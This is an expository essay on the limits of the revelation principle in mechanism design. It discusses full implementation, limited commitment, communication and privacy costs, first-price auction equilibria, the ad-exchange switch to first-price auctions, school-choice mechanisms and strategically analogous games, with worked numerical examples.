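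A direct mechanism cannot include C, because each employee has two types and therefore only two possible reports. Together the two employees can make four pairs of reports. To get 10 in all four possible situations, the manager needs a different pair for each, so no pair is left to trigger the consequences of an accusation. This leaves the manager with the original mechanism and its bad equilibria. Accepting slightly less than 10 would not help, because employees who strictly prefer to lie together would still do so after a tiny change in the rule.

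Whitmeyer's theorem generalises the example. Let S be the set of average payoffs the designer could get in a mechanism's various equilibria, and let V(S) be the value the designer puts on the mechanism. Whitmeyer assumes that V(S) lies between the worst and best payoffs in S, and that a small change in S changes it only slightly. The revelation principle then holds in every environment if and only if

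V(S) = max S for every S.

A manager who assumes the worst equilibrium values the two-answer mechanism at 4 and the three-answer one at 10. A manager who averages the best and worst payoffs values them at 7 and 10. Only a manager who assumes the best equilibrium values them equally, at 10 each.

Economists already knew that optimism was sufficient. To prove that it is also necessary, Whitmeyer takes any set of payoffs that the designer values at less than its maximum and constructs a game from it. The types form a circle, and each person wants to misreport by the same number of steps as the other. The direct mechanism's equilibrium payoffs are exactly the chosen set, but adding one message per person eliminates all of them except the best.

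The theorem is about every environment, so one exception is enough to break the equivalence, even though the employees' preferences are contrived. For example, they enjoy making a correct accusation although the manager cannot tell whether it is correct. Whitmeyer shows that the theorem still holds when people care only about the outcome and their own type, as bidders do, but does not indicate how often bad equilibria cause trouble in practice.

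### Making every equilibrium a good one

A mechanism *partially implements* a rule if at least one of the mechanism's equilibria leads to the outcome the rule requires. It *fully implements* the rule if every equilibrium leads to an outcome the rule allows. The revelation principle is about partial implementation, and economists have studied full implementation separately since the 1970s.

The biblical story of Solomon illustrates the difference. Two women claim the same child, and both know which one is the mother. The king could ask each woman who the mother is, follow their answer if they agree, and punish both severely if they don't. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is agreeing that the impostor is the mother, because neither woman wants to be punished for dissenting.

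*Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2024) reviews *monotonicity*, the condition that Eric Maskin identified in 1977 for cases like this, in which the participants know one another's preferences. Suppose outcome a is right in one situation, and that in a second situation nobody prefers anything to a that they did not already prefer to it in the first. Monotonicity requires that a also be right in the second situation. Any rule that a mechanism fully implements must satisfy this condition, because a combination of actions that leads to a and is an equilibrium in the first situation remains an equilibrium in the second, where nobody has a new reason to depart from it.

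Solomon's rule, which gives the child to its mother, fails this test. Suppose the mother would rather give up the child than see it cut in two, while the impostor would rather see it cut in two than let the other woman have it. If the first woman is the mother, the rule gives her the child. If the second woman is the mother instead, the first still most wants the child for herself, and the second dislikes that outcome less than an impostor would. Neither woman has a new reason to object to giving the first woman the child, yet the rule now gives it to the second. Without money, no mechanism can guarantee that every equilibrium gives the child to its mother.

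With three or more participants, a monotonic rule needs only one further property, *no veto power*, which means that an outcome counts as right if everyone except perhaps one person likes it best. Maskin proved this with a mechanism in which each person names a situation, an outcome and a number:

- If everyone names the same situation and an outcome that is right for it, they get that outcome.
- If one person dissents, they get the outcome they name only if they would like it no better than the agreed one in the situation the others described.
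- In all other cases, the numbers determine whose chosen outcome everyone gets.

When everyone else reports the truth, nobody gains by reporting something different. If everyone agrees on a lie that leads to the wrong outcome, monotonicity ensures that someone can name an alternative that they prefer to that outcome, but would not prefer if the lie were true. When reports disagree more widely, people can change the numbers they submit to get the outcome they want, so the disagreement is stable only if nearly everyone already has their favourite outcome.

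This mechanism asks each person about everybody's preferences, so it is not direct in the sense used here. It also relies on participants knowing those preferences. Matthew Jackson extended the theory in 1991 to people who know only their own type, using a more complicated condition called *Bayesian monotonicity*. Yan finds that in that setting, giving people some information about one another can remove a bad equilibrium. This information can never make a rule incentive compatible if the rule wasn't already, because if honesty is best after every piece of news, it is also best on average.

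Money makes full implementation much easier. Suppose two firms might share a machine worth $100 to a high-type firm and $20 to a low-type firm, and each firm is equally likely to be either type. The designer installs the machine only if both firms report "high", and charges $40 to any firm that reports "high", even if the machine isn't installed. If the other firm is honest, a high-type firm gains $10 on average by reporting "high", while a low-type firm would lose $30. But if each firm expects the other always to report "low", reporting "high" costs $40 and never brings the machine, so it is also an equilibrium for both firms always to report "low".

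Now suppose the designer adds a bet in which the second firm wins $30 if the two reports differ and loses $30 if they match. When the first firm is honest, the bet is fair whatever the second firm reports, so the honest equilibrium is as good for everyone as before. The bet also removes the bad equilibrium, leaving only the honest one. A low-type first firm never reports "high", because the fee exceeds the machine's value, so the first firm reports "high" at most half the time. A high-type second firm therefore gains enough from differing that it always reports "high". This makes it worthwhile for a high-type first firm to report "high" too, and a low-type second firm then does best by reporting "low".

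Whitmeyer proves that, for any equilibrium of any mechanism in which people willingly take part, the designer can use bets of this kind to construct a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest and which earns almost the same on average. The small loss arises because the original mechanism may leave some types indifferent between reports, and the designer has to break the ties.

The result assumes that the designer knows the prior, that types are independent, and that each person cares only about their own type, the outcome and their average payment. It also assumes that any two types of the same person differ in how much they prefer some outcome to another, and that payments have no limit in either direction.

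The bets rely on the condition that people care only about their own type. The bets depend on how often a person gives each report, so they would not detect the two employees who always lie, since each would still say "on schedule" half the time. But if people care only about their own type and types are independent, they are affected only by how often others make each report, not by whether those reports are true. Once the bets have made those frequencies match those of truthful reports, honesty is strictly the best choice.

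Earlier researchers removed bad equilibria from auctions by giving bidders extra messages. Whitmeyer removes such equilibria without extra messages, but this makes the result depend on the prior. If the first firm is a high type with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, a low-type second firm expects to lose $6 on its bet and stays out.

### A designer who acts on what it learns

The discussion so far assumes that the designer keeps its promises. A designer with *limited commitment* can bind itself to some terms but will later use whatever it has learned to its own advantage. People who expect this may hide their type.

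Suppose a company rents out a machine for two months at no cost to itself. A customer values each month at $20 with probability 0.8 and at $10 otherwise. If the company could commit to both months' prices at the start, it would charge $20 each month and earn $32 on average. Now suppose it sets the second month's price after seeing whether the customer rented in the first.

If all high-value customers rented at $20 in the first month, the company would infer that anyone who declined had a low value and would charge them $10 in the second. A high-value customer would then gain $10 by declining. If all of them declined, the company would learn nothing from a refusal and would keep the price at $20, so waiting would gain them nothing. In equilibrium, three quarters of high-value customers rent at once. A customer who declines is then equally likely to have either value, so the company does no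 better by cutting the price and can keep it at $20, and a high-value customer gains nothing by waiting. The company earns 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = $28.

In the direct version, customers report their value, and those who report "high" rent immediately at $20. High-value customers report honestly only three quarters of the time. Honesty is one of their best choices, but the outcome depends on their sometimes lying. To get every customer to report honestly, the company would have to charge those who report "high" only $10 in the first month and refuse to rent to the others until the second month. It would then earn just $26.

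Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved that the example is typical when there is one agent. The designer can still use a direct mechanism in which honesty is an optimal strategy for the agent, but the agent may not always report honestly. The designer therefore needs no more messages than there are types, but must work out how often each type will lie.

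With several agents, even this weaker principle fails. *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2007) describes a counterexample found by Bester and Strausz, which can be read as a manager setting a budget. An adviser knows whether the right budget is 0 or 2, which are equally likely. The manager's loss is the squared distance between the chosen budget and the right one. The adviser's loss is the squared distance between the chosen budget and 0.5 when the right budget is 0, and between the chosen budget and 1.5 when it is 2. A colleague who doesn't know which budget is right always wants a budget of 1, and the colleague's loss is ten times the squared distance from it.

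| What the adviser does | Manager's average loss | Adviser's loss | Colleague's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals the right budget | 0 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Reveals nothing | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reveals it half the time, otherwise makes no comment | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |

The adviser is indifferent throughout. When the adviser makes no comment, the manager chooses 1, which is as far from the adviser's preferred budget as the right budget is. The compromise in the last row requires three messages ("0", "2" and "no comment"), although the adviser has only two types. With two messages, the adviser must reveal either everything or nothing, and each option leaves the manager or the colleague worse off than the compromise does.

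Evans and Reiche point out that money would solve this problem. The colleague could pay the manager 1 in advance to use a mechanism in which the adviser reveals nothing, and both would be better off than under the compromise. Evans and Reiche prove that such payments restore the one-agent result whenever only one agent has private information, but the result can still fail when two agents do. In their example, the second agent reveals their type only if the manager will sometimes take certain actions, and the manager is willing to take them only when unsure about the first agent. The first agent therefore has to stay partly vague, and three messages allow the right degree of vagueness with less loss than two.

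*Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2004) places a noisy device between the agent and the designer. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) develops this idea into a full replacement for the revelation principle when a designer deals repeatedly with one agent. The agent reports a type to the mechanism, which keeps the report secret and gives the designer only a belief about the agent's type. The mechanism must therefore specify what the designer learns as well as what the agent gets.

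In the rental example, all customers can now report honestly. When a customer reports "high", the mechanism sends the company the message "certainly high" with probability 3/4 and "50% likely to be high" with probability 1/4. When a customer reports "low", it always sends "50% likely to be high". Only customers for whom the message is "certainly high" rent in the first month. The company learns the same thing as when a quarter of high-value customers declined, and again earns $28. The company's beliefs must also average to the actual share of high-value customers, and they do, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

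Doval and Skreta prove that any equilibrium of any such relationship has an equivalent in which the agent always takes part and reports honestly, and the mechanism's messages to the designer are correct beliefs. This holds even with infinitely many types or periods, which the method of Bester and Strausz could not handle. They also show that the extra freedom lets a seller of one durable item over two periods earn more by combining posted prices with a form of rationing than by just posting a price in each period. Earlier work had concluded that the seller could do no better than posted prices.

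The designer still needs some commitment. The company has to stick to the current month's terms and must be unable to look at the original report. If a customer suspects that it can look, only partial honesty is possible, as before.

### Reports that are too long

A direct mechanism collects everyone's full type in one step, and a type can be very large. A bidder for 20 different items may have a separate value for each combination, and would then have to report more than a million numbers.

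Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, showed that asking questions in several steps can reduce the communication and computation required from exponential to linear. For example, a customer might want a product with some combination of 20 optional features, when only the supplier knows which of the 1,048,576 combinations it can make. If both report everything at once, the supplier must give a yes-or-no answer for every combination. If the customer reports first, they make 20 choices and the supplier gives one answer. Each additional feature doubles the length of the supplier's report when both report at once, but adds only one choice when the customer goes first.

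Asking in steps can affect incentives, because people who answer later may learn from earlier answers. In Myerson's trading example, honesty was best on average for the seller who valued the item at $0, but not once that seller learned that the buyer had reported $100. A rule that is only Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is best on average, may therefore stop working if the designer breaks it into steps.

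Payments can also cancel the savings in communication, because determining the payments that keep people honest may take many more messages than determining who should get what. Ronald Fadel and Ilya Segal proved that the communication needed for an incentive-compatible mechanism is at most exponential in the communication needed to find the outcome alone. In *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (2020), Dobzinski and Ron constructed a rule for which the increase is exponential. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020) found another exponential gap in communication, between mechanisms that make honesty best whatever others do and those that make it best only when the others also follow the rules.

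These are worst cases, and some of the early examples relied on values with an enormous number of digits. But *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (2021) found an exponential gap for a seller maximising revenue from a single buyer whose values have only a few digits. Indirect mechanisms can therefore avoid some of the communication that full reports require, but they still need extra communication to provide incentives.

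### Making someone else do the calculation

Even a short report can leave the designer with a hard calculation. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example, which Othman and Sandholm restate with numbers in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*. A company has to choose a team for a manager, either with or without people who are friends with each other. The manager gets 1 from a team without friends and 0 from a team with friends, plus 3 if the company satisfies any preference the manager has about the team. The human-resources director gets 2 if the team includes friends. The company wants to maximise the sum of the manager's and director's payoffs.

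A manager with no special preference still slightly prefers a team without friends. The company would rather give this manager a team with friends, for a total of 2 instead of 1. A truthful rule can't do this, because the manager would claim a special preference for a team without friends. The best truthful rule therefore gives the manager a team without friends, so the company has to find one. This may be extremely difficult in a large company, because finding a group of a given size in which no two people are friends is NP-hard.

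Suppose the company instead gives the manager a team without friends only if the manager proposes one. Managers who want such a team may already have one in mind. A manager with no special preference has an incentive to pretend, but must first solve the hard problem of finding one. The total is 1 if they succeed, as under the truthful rule, and 2 if they fail, because they then get a team with friends. The company therefore does at least as well as with the best truthful rule, without having to find a team without friends itself.

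Othman and Sandholm show that such opportunities are rare. They look for mechanisms that match the best truthful one when everyone finds their best lie, and do strictly better whenever someone fails to. No mechanism can have this property if any participant has two types with different profitable lies, because each type could mistakenly tell the other's lie. The designer would have to gain from both mistakes, and the inequalities this requires contradict each other. A designer who hopes to benefit from people's inability to cheat therefore usually also risks a worse result if those people make a different mistake.

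### Reports that reveal too much

The revelation principle also doesn't account for unnecessary disclosure, such as revealing losing bids in a sealed auction. Under Haupt and Hitzig's test, a mechanism is *contextually private* if the designer can tell that a person has one type and not another only when the two types would have led to different outcomes, with everyone else's type held fixed.

A descending auction reveals only what the seller needs to determine the outcome, but a second-price auction cannot do this if the designer has to question one bidder at a time. For example, if the bidders' values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the winner should pay 0.5. If the price rises from zero until only one bidder remains, the seller learns that the lowest bidder dropped out at 0.2, even though any value below 0.5 would have led to the same winner and price. Haupt and Hitzig prove that no other sequence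 of individual questions avoids every such disclosure.

The seller can avoid it by asking how many bidders would pay more than a certain price, without learning which ones. This way, the seller can establish a price of 0.5 before finding out who wants to buy at that price. More advanced cryptography could hide even more, but Haupt and Hitzig note that it may be slow or expensive, and that people who don't understand it may not trust it. In a 2021 survey, for instance, only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim to encrypt their messages end to end.

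### Rival designers and attitudes to risk

The revelation principle also assumes a single designer. Suppose a shop wants to match its competitor's prices. It would have to ask customers what the competitor charges, a fact unrelated to their own tastes. If the competitor's price in turn depends on what customers say about the shop, describing one mechanism requires describing the other, and so on without end.

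*Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts to deal with this problem back to the early 1990s and adds a complication. A designer may gain by privately telling some people how its mechanism works, as when an auctioneer discloses the minimum price to only some of the bidders. In one example, a participant who has been told this will no longer join the others in punishing the designer. A version of the revelation principle still holds if people report both their type and whatever the other designers have privately told them, but what counts as a type then depends on the mechanisms on offer.

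Finally, the proof assumes that people judge gambles by their average utility. If such a person is indifferent between two gambles, they are also indifferent to letting a coin toss decide between them. This may not hold under *cumulative prospect theory*, a leading psychological model in which people distort probabilities. The difference matters because some equilibria require people to randomise between actions, and in the direct version the designer randomises for them. Phade and Anantharam (2021) show in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* that the revelation principle can fail for such people. They restore a version of it by having the designer send each person a private random message before asking for their type. Honesty is then optimal whatever the message, although the outcome may depend on it.

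## What does it cost participants to work out the best action?

In a first-price auction, bidders have to work out their own bids, whereas in the direct version they report their values and the seller works out the bids for them. The revelation principle treats the two as equivalent because it assumes that everyone reaches the equilibrium, however hard it is to find. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the calculation is easy because each bids half their value, but a small change in the setting can make it much harder.

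### Bidders who differ

Suppose that the first bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 2. Hartline uses this case, which Griesmer and colleagues solved in 1967, to show how complex equilibria can become. With value v, the weaker bidder should bid

(2 − √(4 − 3v²)) / 1.5v,

and the stronger bidder should bid

(√(4 + 3v²) − 2) / 1.5v.

| Value | Weaker bidder's bid | Stronger bidder's bid |
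|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.206 | 0.194 |
| 0.8 | 0.465 | 0.361 |
| 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.430 |
| 2.0 | (not possible) | 0.667 |

At any given value, the stronger bidder bids less than the weaker one. A weaker bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.465 and a stronger bidder with a value of 0.9 bids 0.397, so the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

For example, the weaker bidder bids 0.4 with a value of 0.71, while the stronger bidder bids 0.4 with a value of 0.91. For either of them, raising the bid by 0.01 adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of winning. But a bid of 0.4 wins 71% of the time for the stronger bidder, who faces the weaker rival, and 45% of the time for the weaker bidder. The stronger bidder is therefore more likely to pay the extra 0.01, and needs a higher value to make the raise worthwhile.

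One time in twelve, the item goes to the bidder who values it less, even though both bidders shade their bids by exactly the right amount. The average loss is about 0.02, or 2% of the 1.08 that the item would be worth on average if it always went to the bidder who values it more.

A second-price auction avoids this loss, and its bidders don't need a formula. But it would earn the seller only 0.417 on average, compared with 0.459 from the first-price auction. Revenue equivalence doesn't apply, because the two auctions sometimes give the item to different people. A seller who cares about revenue may therefore prefer the first-price auction, even though it is harder for bidders and less efficient.

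### The worst case

With most other distributions, the equilibrium has no formula, so researchers have tried to prove limits on the loss without solving for the bids, as in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016). The *price of anarchy* is the smallest share of the highest possible total value that any equilibrium achieves, across all numbers of bidders and all distributions of their values.

A first-price auction with independent values always achieves at least half of the maximum possible welfare. To see why, let p be the chance that a bidder with value v would win by bidding v/2. This bid would bring an average gain of p × v/2. With probability 1 − p, some rival bids at least v/2, so the highest rival bid averages at least (1 − p) × v/2. The sum of these two amounts is at least v/2. In equilibrium, the bidder gains at least as much as they would by bidding v/2, so their equilibrium gain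 plus the average highest rival bid is also at least v/2.

This applies to whichever bidder values the item most. The average highest rival bid can't exceed the average price the seller receives, so the bidders' gains and the seller's revenue add up to at least half of the highest value, on average. Together they equal the winner's value, which therefore also averages at least half of the highest value.

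Using a well-chosen randomised bid instead of v/2 in the argument raises the guarantee from one half to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Later work raised it to 74%, while the worst known example achieved 86.9%. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, proved that the exact figure is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, so a first-price auction in equilibrium loses at most about 13.5% of the possible value.

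In the worst case, everyone knows that one bidder's value is 1, and that bidder faces many rivals with values no higher than about 0.73. The high bidder knows the rivals are weaker, so he tries to win with a low bid and sometimes loses. Jin and Lu give a simpler example of the same behaviour, with a single rival whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The high bidder randomises between bids of 1/2 and 3/4. A rival with value 3/4 bids 2/3 and wins 55% of the time.

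These guarantees, including the 13.5% limit, apply only if the bidders are in equilibrium. Jin and Lu note that, in general, nobody knew an efficient way to compute even an approximate equilibrium from the distributions of values.

### Bidding in the laboratory

Experimenters can tell each subject what the item is worth to that subject, then compare the subject's bids with the equilibrium. In first-price auctions, people typically bid more than the prediction for bidders who care only about their average gain. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) cites two surveys of this literature, by John Kagel (1995) and by Kagel and Dan Levin (2016).

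High bids could be a sensible response to risk. In the earlier example, bidders who disliked risk bid two thirds of their value instead of half. But risk alone can't explain the higher prices in first-price auctions than in descending auctions that Cox and colleagues reported in 1982, a result Goke and colleagues mention. The two are in effect the same game, so a bidder's attitude to risk should affect both equally.

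Bidders learn the best bid slowly from experience, partly because moderate overbidding costs little. In the running example, a bidder with value 0.6 who bids 0.35 instead of 0.30 expects to gain 0.175 instead of 0.180. Over a few dozen auctions, that 3% difference would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

The loss to the group depends on whether everyone makes the same mistake. If both bidders bid two thirds of their value, the item still goes to the bidder who values it more, but the winner keeps only a third of its value and the seller's revenue rises from 1/3 to 4/9. If only one bidder overbids this way, the item goes to the bidder who values it less one time in eight, and the winner's average value for the item falls by 1.6%.

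### Advertisers learn to shade their bids

Online advertising provided a test with professional bidders and real money. When someone opens a web page, an ad exchange auctions its ad space within milliseconds. Most exchanges used second-price auctions until the late 2010s, when many moved to first-price auctions. Google announced its switch in March 2019.

Goke and colleagues study four groups of websites that switched at different times on an exchange run by Xandr. They use two methods to compare each group with websites that had not yet switched. The first assumes that prices at the two sets of websites would have moved in parallel without the switch. The second gives more weight to the websites and weeks that best match the switching group's earlier prices. The table shows average prices per thousand ads in the 30 days before and after each switch, and the estimated initial effect.

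| Date of switch | Websites | Price before | Price after | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | $0.61 | $0.85 | +73% | +43% |
| September 2019 | 44 | $4.71 | $5.70 | +34% | +25% |
| April 2020 | 15 | $3.07 | $3.72 | +41% | +25% |
| June 2020 | 1 | $1.42 | $2.55 | +63% | no clear effect |

If bidders had moved immediately to the new equilibrium, prices would have settled at a new level right away. Goke and colleagues think that many bidders kept bidding too close to their full value. In the running example, if both bidders bid their full value after a switch, the average price would double from 1/3 to 2/3 and they would gain nothing. If both bid 70% of their value, the average price would rise by 40%.

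The price increases after the three later switches tended to fade. Under the first method, they were no longer statistically significant after one to two months. Under the second, prices came close to their old level after about 10 weeks for the 2019 switch and 15 weeks for the April 2020 switch, though in some versions of the analysis the 2019 group's prices later rose again. Prices after the 2017 switch stayed high for the roughly two months the estimates cover. The June 2020 estimates come from a single website and are very imprecise.

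Bidders could not have missed the change, because each bid request stated the auction type and the websites had told the bidding companies in advance. Goke and colleagues also checked whether advertisers were spending fixed budgets on fewer ads. They found that advertisers spread their money across many websites, and that the number of ads sold fell clearly only after the 2019 switch, from 2.98 million to 1.71 million a day. Daily revenue after that switch fell from about $14,000 to $9,700, despite the higher price per ad.

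The data contain prices but no individual bids. Miguel Alcobendas and Robert Zeithammer had bids for one publisher that switched in early 2019. Goke and colleagues report that this study found bidders still shading too little for about half of the advertisements three months later. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that some exchanges reported significant revenue losses after switching. According to the reports it cites, bidders took time to adapt.

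Some advertisers could leave the calculation to the exchange's own bidding algorithm, which worked out their bids much as the seller would in the direct version of the auction. In three of the four switches on Xandr, the price rose less for advertisers who used the algorithm than for everyone else. Bidder size predicted the increase less well, since prices rose most for small bidders and least for medium-sized ones.

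Exchanges had a reason to impose this work on bidders. Under second-price rules, sellers often saw a large gap between the two highest bids and introduced automatic minimum prices to capture some of it. Advertisers suspected that exchanges were setting these minimums after seeing the bids, so that the winner paid almost their full bid. If the seller can do that, honest bidding is not safe in a second-price auction. A first-price bidder has a harder calculation but knows what they will pay if they win.

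### Choosing a school

Many cities ask families to rank schools and then use an algorithm to assign places. A family may take part in such a mechanism only once or twice, so it has little chance to learn from experience.

Under the *Boston mechanism*, each school first admits only students who ranked it first, using a lottery if there are too many, and these admissions are final. It then offers any remaining places to students who ranked it second, and so on. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full. Under *deferred acceptance*, all admissions are provisional until the end. A student rejected by their first choice can still displace someone with a lower priority at their second choice, so ranking their true favourite first doesn't hurt their chances at the others, and ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy.

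Suppose three families want places at three schools, X, Y and Z, with one place each. All three value X at 10, Y at 8 and Z at 0. Under deferred acceptance with a lottery, everyone ranks the schools honestly and expects 6. Under the Boston mechanism, one family realises it can secure Y by ranking it first, and gets 8. The other two rank the schools honestly and compete for X. The loser gets Z, so each expects 5. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez showed in a 2008 model that sophisticated families can gain from the Boston mechanism in this way while naive ones lose.

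However, the Boston mechanism also lets families show how strongly they prefer one school to another. Suppose that the three families still all prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but now differ in how much they like Y:

| Family | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z | Expected value, deferred acceptance | Expected value, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
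| Third | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6.33 | 9 |

Under deferred acceptance, the three families submit identical rankings, which don't show that the third would be almost as happy with Y. Under the Boston mechanism, the third family ranks Y first and is certain to get it, leaving the first two to compete for X. This is an equilibrium, and all three families do better than under deferred acceptance. The third family gives up its chance of X to be certain of Y, which only a family that likes Y would do.

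### Wrong beliefs in New Haven

The Boston mechanism can therefore help or harm families, depending largely on whether they know their chances of admission. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2018), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, measured this in New Haven, Connecticut, which used a version of the Boston mechanism for its high schools. They interviewed 417 families at home in 2015 and 2017, after the children had applied, and linked the answers to the district's records.

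The families estimated the chances they would have had of getting into particular schools with particular applications, and were off by an average of 37 percentage points. They were too optimistic by about 8 points on average, but many were far too pessimistic. They also underestimated how much ranking a school lower reduced their chances. Fewer of them correctly described key features of the mechanism than would have done so by guessing at random.

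Many families nevertheless tried to be strategic. Among those who applied, 32% ranked a school first that was not their favourite. In 48% of these cases, the school they ranked first was harder to get into than their favourite, so they gave up a better chance at a school they liked more.

Strength of preference did affect choices, as the theory suggests. The 2017 survey asked families whether they would risk a guaranteed place at their second-favourite school for a chance at their favourite. Of those who would, 24% had ranked a school other than their favourite first, compared with 39% of those who would not.

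To compare the two effects, Kapor and colleagues estimated how much families valued each school and simulated a switch to deferred acceptance. If everyone reported honestly, the switch would benefit the average family as much as shortening the journey to school by 3.9 miles. That is 27% of the benefit families got from the existing system compared with attending their neighbourhood school. Poorer families would gain more. But when the researchers assumed instead that families knew their true chances of admission, the same method produced an average loss equivalent to 1.8 miles.

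Another simulation kept the existing mechanism but gave every family accurate beliefs. The gain was 4.5 miles, slightly more than under deferred acceptance. The mechanism could therefore work well for families who understood it. But making families' beliefs accurate might be difficult, since those who used the district's information had beliefs no more accurate than those of other families.

The interviews took place after families had learned their results, which could have affected their memories. Only 72% of applicants correctly recalled which school they had ranked first, but excluding the other applicants did not change the findings.

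Strategic rankings also mislead a district that wants to know which schools are popular. One arts school was the favourite of 19% of students but came first on only 11% of applications. An engineering school was the favourite of 10.5% but came first on 22%.

### Mistakes when honesty is best

People also misreport when they have nothing to gain from it. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, by Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer, documents this in admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. The programmes use a form of deferred acceptance in which ranking truthfully is a dominant strategy for applicants. Applicants rank combinations of programme and funding, such as "programme A with a scholarship" and "programme A without one".

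Hassidim and colleagues found that applicants often ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding. This ranking can never improve their chances of admission, and they lose the scholarship whenever they could have had it. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the organisers had emphasised in many ways that it was safe to rank honestly. Applicants also had plenty of time to learn the rules. Perhaps some thought that asking for money would make a programme less likely to admit them, as it might in an ordinary application.

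Participants may therefore misreport even under a truthful mechanism, so a fair comparison with another mechanism has to allow for mistakes under both. Kapor and colleagues simulated many ways families might misreport under deferred acceptance, and deferred acceptance still did better than New Haven's mechanism.

Participants' beliefs still matter under a truthful mechanism. In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues point out that families must find out about schools before they can rank them. A family that is too confident of getting into the first few schools on its list may not look for others. They found that live feedback on admission chances helped applicants search more effectively.

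The economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2017 that some dominant strategies are easier to recognise than others. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where someone could depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Bidding one's true value in a sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. For a bidder with value 0.6, the worst result of bidding 0.6 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best result of bidding 0.8 is to win at a price near zero and gain almost 0.6. The bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid to see that 0.6 is better.

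In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. A bidder who values the item at 0.6 can gain nothing by staying in once the price reaches 0.6. Below that price, leaving brings nothing, and staying risks nothing as long as the bidder leaves at 0.6. The best strategy is therefore obvious in Li's sense. In Li's laboratory tests, people chose their dominant strategy more often when it was obvious. In the theory, an ascending auction in which bidders can't see others drop out is the same game as a second-price auction, but the two can differ greatly in how easy they are to play.

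### Carrying experience from one mechanism to another

Explaining a harder form of a game in terms of an easier one may help people play it. Feffer and Tokarski describe a 2022 experiment in which Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch told bidders in a sealed second-price auction that their bids would determine when they dropped out of a simulated ascending auction. The bidders made substantially fewer mistakes, although the game had not changed.

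Feffer and Tokarski build a theory of when understanding can carry over in this way, including between games that really are different. They call two mechanisms *strategically analogous* if, after relabelling each person's actions and types, the payoffs in one match those in the other, apart from a change of scale and starting point. Let U be a person's payoff in the first mechanism and U′ in the second, and let a be everyone's actions in the first. The condition is that

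U′(t, α(a)) = k(t) × U(τ(t), a) + m(t),

where α relabels the actions, τ relabels the types, and k(t) is positive. The terms k(t) and m(t) can't affect which action is best. A person of type t in the second mechanism therefore faces the same choice as a person of type τ(t) in the first.

For example, suppose the minimum price in a first-price auction rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A bidder with value 0.7 can find her new best bid with the same reasoning as before, by treating this as the old auction with everyone's value reduced by 0.1. She works out what she would bid there with a value of 0.6, then adds 0.1.

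Feffer and Tokarski prove that no such relabelling connects first-price and second-price auctions. This fits the experience of the advertisers, whose skill at bidding under second-price rules helped them little after the switch. Even a small rule change can stop two auctions from being analogous. Auctions with different entry fees are analogous to one another, but not to an auction with no fee, because even a small fee means bidders must consider how likely they are to win before deciding whether to enter.

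This matters most where the same people face many variations of a mechanism. In Chile, drug suppliers may bid in hundreds of hospital auctions, each with its own formula for weighing price against quality. If the formula subtracts a fixed number of points for each extra dollar, changing the weight on price preserves the analogy. If it scores each price relative to the lowest one, changing the weight generally breaks the analogy, because suppliers with low quality scores may gain a chance of winning where they had none.

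The theory shows when bidders could apply what they know about one mechanism to another, but not whether they will. It assumes that they understand the first mechanism and recognise how the second corresponds to it, and it doesn't measure how difficult either step is.

### Computing a good auction

The designer, too, must work out how bidders would respond to each set of rules under consideration, unless the search is only for the best truthful auction, in which case the designer can take honest reports as given.

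Ho and colleagues, whose auction with type-dependent bids appeared earlier, have developed a faster way to do this by computer. One neural network represents the rule for choosing the winner, and others represent the bidders' strategies. Winners pay their own bids. The program adjusts the rule based on how revenue would change once the bidders had adapted. Calculating this change exactly is slow, so the program estimates it by comparing the equilibrium of the bidders' game with that of a slightly altered version.

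| Setting with two bidders | Computed pay-your-bid auction | Truthful benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One item, similar bidders | 0.404 | 0.417 |
| One item, different bidders | 0.435 | 0.453 |
| Two items, similar bidders | 0.842 | 0.878 |

The computed auctions earn 96–97% of the benchmark revenues. The benchmark is the best possible revenue for one item and the revenue found by another neural network for two. The shortfall in the first row comes from the method, since a first-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5 would earn the full 0.417. Ho and colleagues wanted to show that simple payment rules can come close to truthful auctions, not that they can beat them.

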